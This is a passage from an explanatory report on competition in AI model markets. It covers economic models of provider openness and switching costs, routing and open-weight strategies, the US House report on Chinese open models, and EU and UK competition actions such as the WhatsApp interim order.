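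A developer that used the first model heavily knows its weaknesses and can adapt it more cheaply next time. The term 1 + kQ₁ represents this effect, where k is the strength of learning. But the provider's openness also helps the newcomer, because developers can reuse published tools and methods with other models. For example, the fine-tuning tool LlamaFactory works with more than 100 language models. The cost of switching therefore includes 1 + η₁.

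Both providers charge the same low fee in the second period, so the developer stays if its private experience saves it at least as much (kQ₁) as the public resources would save it with the newcomer's model (η₁).

In one of Xu and colleagues' numerical examples, the developer earns 5 per unit of use, the provider charges either 2.5 or 0.5, c is 1, and openness ranges from 0 to 1.5. If k is 0.2, the provider charges the higher fee and openness is at its maximum, the developer builds a product of quality 3.125. Its experience is worth 0.2 × 3.125, or 0.625, which is less than the openness level of 1.5, so it leaves. If the provider cuts openness to 0.33, quality falls to 1.67. The developer's experience is then worth 0.33, the same as openness, so it stays.

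### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The provider has three strategies worth considering. In Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens its model fully and accepts that the developer will leave. Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the developer uses it more and pays more before leaving. In Defend, the provider keeps the high fee but withholds enough information and tools to make switching unattractive. In Dominate, it charges the low fee from the start. The developer then uses the model so heavily that the experience it gains keeps it from leaving, even though the model is quite open.

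The table gives the provider's total profit from each strategy in the same example.

| Strength of learning, k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | **7.9** | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 7.8 | 8.8 | **9.5** | 1.41 |

As the strength of learning, k, increases, openness falls and then rises. When k is 0.10, the provider would have to cut openness to 0.14 to keep the developer, and it would lose more revenue now than it would gain later. Once k passes 0.19, keeping the developer becomes worthwhile, so the provider cuts openness from 1.5 to about 0.32. Openness then rises slowly, because a developer that learns more from each use will stay even when switching is a little easier. When k reaches about 0.24, the provider cuts its fee, use increases, and openness jumps to about 1.1.

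A customer therefore can't judge a provider's intentions from openness alone. A provider that expects to lose its customers may make its model fully open, but even one that expects to keep them may make its model almost fully open.

### When a rule requiring openness does harm

If a government requires full openness in the first period, nothing changes under Harvest. Under Defend, welfare (the profits of all three firms plus the benefit to users) always rises, because the fee stays the same and adaptation becomes cheaper.

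Under Dominate, the rule makes switching so attractive that the provider can no longer keep the developer. The provider therefore has no reason to charge a low fee and raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. When k is 0.26, the higher fee reduces first-period welfare from 29.6 to 16.6. Second-period welfare rises from 129.1 to 137.5 because the newcomer's model is easier to adapt, but total welfare still falls from 158.7 to 154.2. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

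The trap does occur in the mathematics, but in this example only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis allows. When k is 0.25, the same rule raises welfare from 145.4 to 154.2.

The trap can also disappear if some of the developer's experience carries over to the newcomer's model. Xu and colleagues add a second learning rate for this transferable experience. In the example, the trap disappears once this rate passes about 0.005, less than 2% of the highest value of k. The provider then finds it harder to keep the developer, so it has less reason to offer the low fee that the rule would eliminate. Verint's old prompt worked well with new models, which suggests that some experience carries over at least this well in practice.

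A rule can also help if the newcomer must pay to enter the market. The established provider may then limit openness just enough to make entry unprofitable and charge the high fee in both periods. In the example, full openness brings the newcomer in, and welfare rises even after subtracting its entry costs.

### Mergers and subsidies in the same model

A merger that commits the developer to one model is profitable only if experience with that model is valuable enough. In the example, the merger raises the two firms' joint profit when k is above about 0.12, but it benefits users only when k is above about 0.17. Between those values, the firms would want to merge even though users would be worse off. Letting the merged firm use the newcomer's model for part of its work reduces any harm.

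A subsidy for each unit of model use can also help or harm, depending on how the provider responds. A small subsidy may move a provider from Defend to Harvest, where it opens its model fully and all three firms and the users gain, before counting the cost to the government. But a provider that would have chosen Dominate may switch to Defend. In a second example, a subsidy of 0.5 leads the provider to raise its fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so the developer pays 2.0 after the subsidy, two and a half times as much as before. The provider also becomes less open, and users get a worse product.

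These results depend on strong assumptions. A single developer picks the quality of its product for the current period without considering what it will learn. The two models are equally capable, providers choose between two fees, and the newcomer always charges the lower one. Xu and colleagues also assume that the developer pays the provider to host the model, as Alibaba's cloud customers do with Qwen. A developer that downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere pays no such fee, so the provider has less power to raise prices in response to an openness rule.

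They also have not estimated k for any real product. They suggest randomly giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then measuring how much work each team needs to bring that model and a rival's model to the same standard. Until someone does this, the trap is a good reason to watch prices after an openness rule takes effect, but only a weak argument against adopting the rule.

### Sending work to several providers

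A developer can also make it easier to switch providers by using routing software. This software sends a product's requests to several models, translates them into the format each provider accepts, and can redirect them if one provider has an outage.

Routing can save money when much of the work is easy. Suppose a developer spends $10,000 a month on a leading model, $8,000 of it on easy requests that a smaller model can handle for a tenth of the price. Sending those requests to the smaller model cuts the bill to $2,800. If the smaller model fails on one easy request in ten and the leading model has to redo them, the bill rises to $3,600.

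Good evidence from real products is scarce. The food-delivery company DoorDash reviews its engineers' code with a system that sends harder tasks to an American model and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. DoorDash said this system worked better and cost less than its earlier one, according to Eastern Mirror. But Quartz (2026), citing a CNBC report, says that both Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 had outperformed DoorDash's previous Anthropic models at lower cost. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from using newer models rather than from dividing the work.

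Routing software also doesn't seem to make developers respond to a shutdown sooner. Only 3% of the changes in Kim's study were in products that already had it, and 70% of those came after the shutdown, about the same share as for products without it. Kim credits the software with making the fix smaller, but the median change added 20 lines in products that had it and eight in those that didn't, though the products with it may have been more complex.

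An abstraction layer makes it easy to send a request to another model, but the developer still has to know that the answer will be good enough. A product with ten kinds of task and four possible models has 40 combinations to test, and each new version of a model adds ten more. Developers that skip these tests can switch quickly in an emergency, but they can't be sure whether the new model will do each task well enough.

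The developer also becomes dependent on the router. If the router fails, the product may lose access to every model at once. The router's owner can also raise prices or favour some models over others. Cursor, for instance, sells a router and makes some of the models available through it.

### Running an open-weight model

A developer that downloads a model's weights can keep using the model after its maker stops supporting it. The developer can run the model itself or pay a specialised host, and for popular open models it can choose among many hosts.

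Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything. Verint's test is better evidence on quality, because Verint compared open and closed models on the same task and found an open one that was cheaper and at least as good as the model it replaced. However, Verint's product answers questions from documents supplied with each request, so the result may not hold for difficult coding or research.

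Open weights reduce dependence on a model's maker, but they don't make the model easy to remove. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, though it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The embedded model would probably take longer to replace because DoorDash had built more of the surrounding software for it.

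The developer still needs chips or a host, and engineers to keep the system secure. It also depends on others to release better weights. New versions may come under different licences, and some licences now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The developer can keep using the old weights under the old terms, but they fall further behind each time a rival adopts a better model.

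### Training a model of one's own

Many companies that say they have their own model have adapted someone else's, as Harvey and Cursor did with Kimi. Azoulay and colleagues recount a leaked Google memo from May 2023, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", which argued that the falling cost of fine-tuning would help open-source developers overtake the leaders. Adapting a model has become much easier, and its cost has fallen as the memo predicted, but that doesn't help a company that wants to train a leading base model.

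Adapting a model can make a developer more dependent on it. The more a company trains a particular base model, the more it has to redo when a better one arrives. In Kim's study, fine-tuned products needed by far the largest changes. The company can keep its data and tests, which are probably its best protection because they are useful with any base model.

A developer that trains its own foundation model from scratch no longer depends on another company's weights, but it needs specialised staff, a large and steady supply of computing power, and investors willing to fund each new version before the last one has earned back its cost. Cursor sold itself to SpaceX largely to get computing power. For most downstream developers, meeting these needs is a bigger risk than being exposed to one supplier's prices.

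A mixed approach suits many products better. A developer can run an adapted open model for routine work, buy access to a leading closed model for hard cases, and regularly test at least one alternative to each. The developer still depends on several companies, but no single one can shut down the product.

### The argument over Chinese open models

Open weights are the cheapest of these alternatives for many companies, and many of the best open models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, published a report on American companies' use of these Chinese models. Their committees had spent seven months questioning Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the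 committees also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

The chairmen concluded that companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model offers all three. They warned that China was using low prices, supported by state funds and subsidised computing, to create lasting dependence. They compared this with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after official warnings, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

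IANS reported recommendations to bar Chinese models from work on federal contracts and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. The recommendations also included a national effort to develop American open models and an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. The chairmen warned that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*. But DoorDash estimated six months for its hardest case, and a Chinese supplier can't switch off weights that an American company has already downloaded. The committees acknowledged that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

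Their worries about hidden behaviour and traceability are harder to dismiss. A model may contain security flaws that ordinary tests miss, and a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Cursor sold Composer 2 under its own name, and customers learned that it was based on Kimi only after an independent developer identified the base model.

Four months earlier, much of the industry had argued against restricting open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argued that open models prevent lock-in, increase competition and let customers keep control of the knowledge they build with AI. It asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared data and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". The signatories admitted that nobody can recall weights after release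 and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need capable models too and that outsiders can inspect open ones for flaws.

The letter had 25 signatories at first, according to Fortune (2026), and 235 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft later put the number at more than 270. The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and DoorDash, but Anthropic wasn't on the August list. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the servers, and DoorDash saves money by using the models.

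The letter appeared during a debate in Washington about banning Chinese models, but it does not mention China. According to Fortune, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists the day before that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban.

Both sides want more American open models, so they disagree mainly about what companies should use until those exist. They also disagree about distillation. The letter defends it as a normal way to improve models and calls for narrow remedies against unlawful copying. The chairmen, citing federal investigations, accuse major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to copy American models' abilities. If Congress adopted the chairmen's restrictions, federal contractors would need to know what every model in the tools they buy was derived from, so the bill of materials would have to be in place before the restrictions.

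## What have competition authorities and lawmakers done about market power in AI?

A developer can protect itself by using several suppliers only if several exist and are willing to deal with it. Competition authorities have four main tools for keeping that choice available.

| Tool | When it applies | What the authority must establish | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | When one firm gains influence over another | The deal counts as a merger and would substantially reduce competition | UK reviews of the cloud partnerships |
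| Abuse-of-dominance cases | After a firm has acted | The firm is dominant and its conduct harms competition | Rival chatbots' access to WhatsApp |
| Rules for designated firms | Before any misconduct | Other businesses depend on the firm, and its position is likely to last | UK and EU inquiries into cloud services |
| Information duties | All the time | The firm falls within the rule | The EU's AI Act |

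### Why partnerships and hiring deals can escape merger control

An authority reviewing a deal first has to decide whether it is a merger. The answer is obvious when one company buys another. It is less clear when a cloud company buys a minority stake in a model developer and signs a long supply contract, because the cloud company may gain a lot of influence without taking control.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can review a deal only if it gives one firm lasting control of another. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft had not gained such control of OpenAI. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives a firm only "material influence" over another's policy, but the deal must also pass a size test based on the target's UK turnover or the firms' share of a UK market.

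| Deal | CMA decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but cleared | No realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside its powers | Failed the test of size |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: outside its powers | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside its powers | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not gone on to gain control |

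In three of these decisions, the CMA did not reach the question of whether the partnership harms competition. Its reasoning on Amazon is now out of date. The turnover threshold has since risen from £70 million to £100 million, but Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have passed the new threshold in that quarter alone if about 1% of that revenue came from UK customers. The CMA would still have to show that Amazon's newer investments had given it material influence over Anthropic.

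Hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying the company is another way around merger rules. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, including two of its founders, and licensed its technology, but bought no shares. The CMA treated the team and its know-how as a business that had changed hands. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but the deal was too small to meet the EU's thresholds for review. Several member states asked the Commission to review it anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in another case that countries couldn't refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

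In 2025 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of his colleagues in a similar deal. Such deals may deserve more attention than partnerships, because a start-up that loses most of its staff rarely competes again, whereas OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft.

### Cloud services

In July 2025 a CMA inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud services, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It blamed charges for moving data out, technical differences between clouds, and licensing terms that made Microsoft's software more expensive to run on rivals' clouds. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA write rules of conduct for each. The recommendation didn't bind either company.

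The EU's Data Act, which is not specific to AI, has required cloud companies to help customers switch providers since September 2025, and it bans charges for leaving from 12 January 2027. The ban will help a model developer less than an ordinary business, because most of the developer's cost of moving is likely to be adapting its software to different chips, which the ban doesn't cover.

In November 2025 the Commission also opened two investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for large platforms. It aimed to finish them within 12 months. Neither cloud met the law's usual numerical thresholds, which are based on monthly users and suit a search engine better than a cloud with fewer but much larger customers. The Commission opened a third inquiry into whether the law's obligations fit cloud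 computing.

### American inquiries

The FTC's study of the cloud partnerships ended with a staff report and no charges. In November 2024, news outlets reported that the agency had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses.

A court case about search has so far affected AI more directly. After a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped that demand in March 2025, and in April 2026 Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion more in Anthropic. In September 2025 the judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. Google can still pay phone makers to install Gemini, but it can't pay them to exclude rival assistants.

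### The dispute over WhatsApp

Authorities have acted fastest over WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Here the model providers were the ones asking for access. Companies such as OpenAI had let people chat with their assistants through WhatsApp's API, which businesses use to connect their systems to the service.

The Italian Competition Authority began investigating Meta in July 2025 because Meta had built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp and displayed it more prominently than competing services. On 15 October Meta introduced terms that banned other general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's API. The authority announced on 24 December that Meta must suspend those terms immediately (*A576*, 2025), about three weeks before they were due to take full effect.

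The European Commission had opened its own case that month. Meta readmitted rivals to WhatsApp in March 2026 but charged them a fee. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. It found that, "at first sight", Meta was dominant in consumer messaging in Europe, had refused access to infrastructure it had built for others and previously opened to them, and had then set a fee that amounted to the same refusal (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

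The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law, but it can impose interim measures if an infringement seems likely at first sight and competition would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. It had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of annual turnover, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

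Meta replied that the Commission had let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The objection has some force, because permanently free access is hard to justify if serving the assistants costs money. But Meta had given all of them free access until it had its own assistant to promote. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, though she gave no details.

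The full decision also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. In August, Ferrari and Hirst (2026) reported in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* that Meta had challenged the order in the EU's General Court. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, and Ribera (2026) said she hoped to decide the case before then.

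The Italian case ended in June without a ruling on the merits. According to MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026), the Commission had extended its investigation to Italy in April, so the national authority could no longer pursue the case.

The Commission's reasoning could matter to downstream developers. A model provider's API is also infrastructure built for others to use, so a provider that closed it to competing products might face the same argument. But the rule applies only to dominant firms, and the Commission's finding concerned messaging, where Meta has no close rival. An authority would find it harder to show that OpenAI or Anthropic dominates the supply of models while developers can choose between them and Google.

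### What model providers must tell developers

The EU's AI Act is mainly a safety law, but it also gives downstream developers a right to information. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models, have had to give developers enough documentation to understand what a model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. It must cover:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the uses the provider forbids
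- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the tools and instructions needed to build it into a product
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the provider selected them
- its licence.

Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Makers of free, open-weight models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

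This documentation makes it easier to compare suppliers, but the Act doesn't require a provider to offer developers the same speed, price or access as its own products. A developer in Windsurf's position would have known more about Claude, but its access to the model would have been no more secure.

A developer that modifies a model can become a provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. For a model of fixed size, computing is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, so a developer adapting a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about five trillion to reach the threshold. If CoCounsel's 30,000 legal questions averaged 1,000 tokens each, training on them once would use 30 million tokens, or 0.0002% of the original training.

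Most fine-tuning is therefore far below the limit, but Cursor's may not be. If the 85% of Composer 2.5 that Cursor credits to its own work is a share of computing, Cursor used more than five times as much computing as the maker of the base model. It would then have a provider's duties in the EU, although these would cover only its own modifications.

The Act has a separate rule for what it calls high-risk systems, which are finished systems for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on the system, changes it substantially, or puts a product meant for something else to a high-risk use. Suppliers of components must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them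 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### When a well-meant rule backfires

Governments can also try to make downstream developers compete harder, or subsidise the computing they use. Qian and colleagues compare these policies in a model with one provider and two developers, which fine-tune the same foundation model and sell to the same users. The provider first sets its fees for fine-tuning and inference. The developers then decide how much data to prepare, and finally set their prices. The first developer's sales are:

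d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θ(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + φ(q₁ − q₂)

A product's price is p and its quality is q. θ measures how readily users move to the cheaper product, and φ how readily they move to the better one. Quality is again α + V, where α is the foundation model's quality and V is the improvement from the developer's data. That improvement costs the developer c_V × V² in data preparation and the provider c_F × V² in computing, so doubling V quadruples both costs.

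A government can raise θ by making prices easier to compare, as American regulators did when they required ticket sellers to show the full price upfront. It can raise φ by making quality easier to judge, for instance by stopping false claims. The FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer".

To see how price competition can backfire, suppose α is 9, φ is 0.1, and a new rule raises θ from 0.1 to 0.5. In the low-cost case, c_V is 0.3 and c_F is 0.15. In the high-cost case, c_V is 0.6 and c_F is 0.3.

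| | Low costs, before | Low costs, after | High costs, before | High costs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement from data | 11.5 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Price users pay | 12.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Benefit to users, after paying | 74.7 | 58.4 | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| Each developer's profit | 8.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Provider's profit | 86.4 | 76.4 | 40.2 | 43.1 |

The rule lowers prices whether costs are high or low, but it harms users when costs are low. A developer that earns less on each sale has less reason to attract users with a better product, so it prepares less data. When costs are low, data accounts for much of the product's quality, so users lose more from the decline in quality than they gain from the lower price. When costs are high, developers were already adding little data, so the main effect on users is the lower price.

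The developers earn more in the low-cost case even though the rule was meant to make them compete. They spend less on preparing data, and the provider cuts its fine-tuning fee sharply to encourage them to use more. Together these savings exceed the revenue they lose.

A rule that strengthens competition on quality always benefits users in this model. If φ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the high-cost case, with θ still at 0.1, users' benefit rises from 16.2 to 19.8 and the provider's profit from 40.2 to 44.5. Each developer's profit falls from 8.3 to 7.4 because developers spend more trying to outdo each other, which gives them a reason to oppose the policy that most reliably helps users.

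Beijing covers up to 30% of some companies' AI computing costs, and Shenzhen up to 50%. Such subsidies work best in the low-cost case, where rules on price competition work worst. In that case, a 30% subsidy costs the government 18.5 and increases users' benefit by 27.9. In the high-cost case, it costs 1.6 and users gain only 1.2, because improving quality remains expensive even with the subsidy. Too high a rate can waste money in either case, since developers then prepare data that costs more than it is worth to users. The paper swaps the two cases in one paragraph of policy advice, but its formal results agree with this example.

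The right policy can therefore change as computing gets cheaper. A rule that makes prices easier to compare could help users at first but harm them a few years later, and a subsidy that was wasteful could become worthwhile.

The economic model explains little about the conflicts behind the WhatsApp and Cursor cases, because it assumes a provider that has no rivals and sells no product of its own. In the model, the provider's profit and the users' benefit always rise and fall together, since both depend on how much users buy. The model also assumes that developers pay the provider to fine-tune its foundation model, a service that OpenAI is withdrawing.

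### Besanson's "neutral inference"

*The Inference Bottleneck* proposes rules for providers that do compete with their customers. Under "neutral inference", a designated provider would have four obligations.

| Obligation | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|
| Equal service | Give developers service about as good as its own products get, and publish figures on speed, errors and usage limits |
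| Open routing | Keep records of which tools its assistant could have used, which it chose, and any commercial ties that affected which tools were eligible |
| Fair terms | Charge similar customers similar prices, and not punish those that also use other providers |
| Open tiers | Publish its reasons for restricting a model, admit everyone with a comparable need, and set out the conditions for wider release |

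The first obligation has exceptions for preventing abuse, meeting legal requirements and offering volume discounts. Besanson would also allow a quality gap of perhaps 10% to 15%, because providers would invest less in infrastructure if they could gain nothing by using it for their own products. He calls the range a suggestion, not a result of his model.

Under Besanson's proposal, an authority would designate a provider only if all four of these conditions were met: developers depend heavily on its service, it competes with them in several markets, they would find it hard to switch, and an audit shows a quality gap above 0.1 on Besanson's scale. A restricted model can also meet the fourth condition if the tier gap multiplied by the share of customers excluded is more than 0.2 and the provider hasn't given an adequate explanation. Besanson's estimates put that figure between 0.24 and 0.38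 for Claude Mythos Preview.

He concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four conditions. But the fourth requires discrimination to have been measured, and his figures for the two companies only estimate their incentives. Under his rule, an authority would have to run the audit before designating either company.

The proposal would have helped more in some of the 2026 disputes than in others. When Google rationed Meta's use of Gemini, the equal-service rule would have given investigators a reason to check whether Google's own products faced similar cuts. The proposal's effect on OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor is less clear, because it doesn't specify whether distrust of a customer's owner justifies treating that customer differently.

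Besanson prefers these rules to the alternatives. Splitting providers from their applications would remove the motive to discriminate but lose the savings from running both, and tying prices to cost would weaken the incentive to innovate. Ordinary antitrust cases can be precise, but he estimates that they take five to ten years. Interim measures can sometimes shorten that delay, as with the WhatsApp order, which came eight months after Meta's ban.

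His estimate that neutral inference would be worth $40–55 billion a year is much weaker than the case for the rules. It depends on a guess about how much discrimination costs each user. For Google, he assumes $12 a year per user and more than five billion users, which comes to more than $60 billion, but his table gives $45 billion.

### Act now or wait?

Stucke and Ezrachi argue for acting early. Competition officials have told them that their agencies missed the forces that made Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft so powerful. Later fines and years-long cases didn't restore competition, and keeping a market open is much easier than reopening it. Stucke and Ezrachi also cite a finding that half of American listed companies disappear within about ten and a half years, which makes the long dominance of these five unusual.

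They add that Meta's shares rose by more than 20% the day after senators attacked its chief executive in January 2024, and infer that investors saw no threat to its dominance. The rise is weak evidence for this, because Meta had just reported strong results and announced its first dividend.

Those who favour waiting to intervene can point to how often the leading model changes and how quickly prices have fallen. If an authority had designated OpenAI as the lasting leader in models in 2023, Anthropic's rise would soon have cast doubt on that decision. A challenge to Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's models might have taken years, and the companies might have dropped those rights before it succeeded. Complying with rules also costs small firms more relative to their revenue, so a badly timed rule could protect the leaders it was meant to restrain.

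Whether to act early depends on how likely entrenchment is and how costly each mistake would be. Suppose an unnecessary rule would cost $1 billion and failing to prevent entrenchment would cost $4 billion. If the rule would work, acting early is worthwhile whenever the chance of entrenchment is above 20%. So people who agree that the market for models is competitive today can still disagree about whether to act.

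The OECD recommends a middle course. It warns that early action may hamper innovation, while late action may leave concentration too entrenched to remedy easily. It advises governments to:

- make data, computing and skills easier to obtain
- remove barriers to investment for small firms and let companies test products under supervision
- monitor markets in real time and promote systems that work together
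- examine acquisitions and partnerships that could lock in users or shut out rivals
- coordinate across borders, and with energy and digital regulators at home.

Most of the OECD's advice would do little harm if the market stayed competitive. But the OECD doesn't say what evidence should lead authorities to move from monitoring to intervention, which is the point in dispute. Its advice on access to computing also needs care, since in Qian and colleagues' model a subsidy can cost more than users gain from it.

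The case for acting early is stronger in some layers than in others. Turnover among leading models is a good reason to be patient about models, but that reason doesn't apply to cloud services, where hardly any customers switch, or to WhatsApp, whose users stay because their friends are there. Authorities can also choose measures that are easy to undo. If the Commission finds that Meta did nothing wrong, Meta can start charging again. Without the measure, an assistant that lost its European users in the meantime might never get them back.
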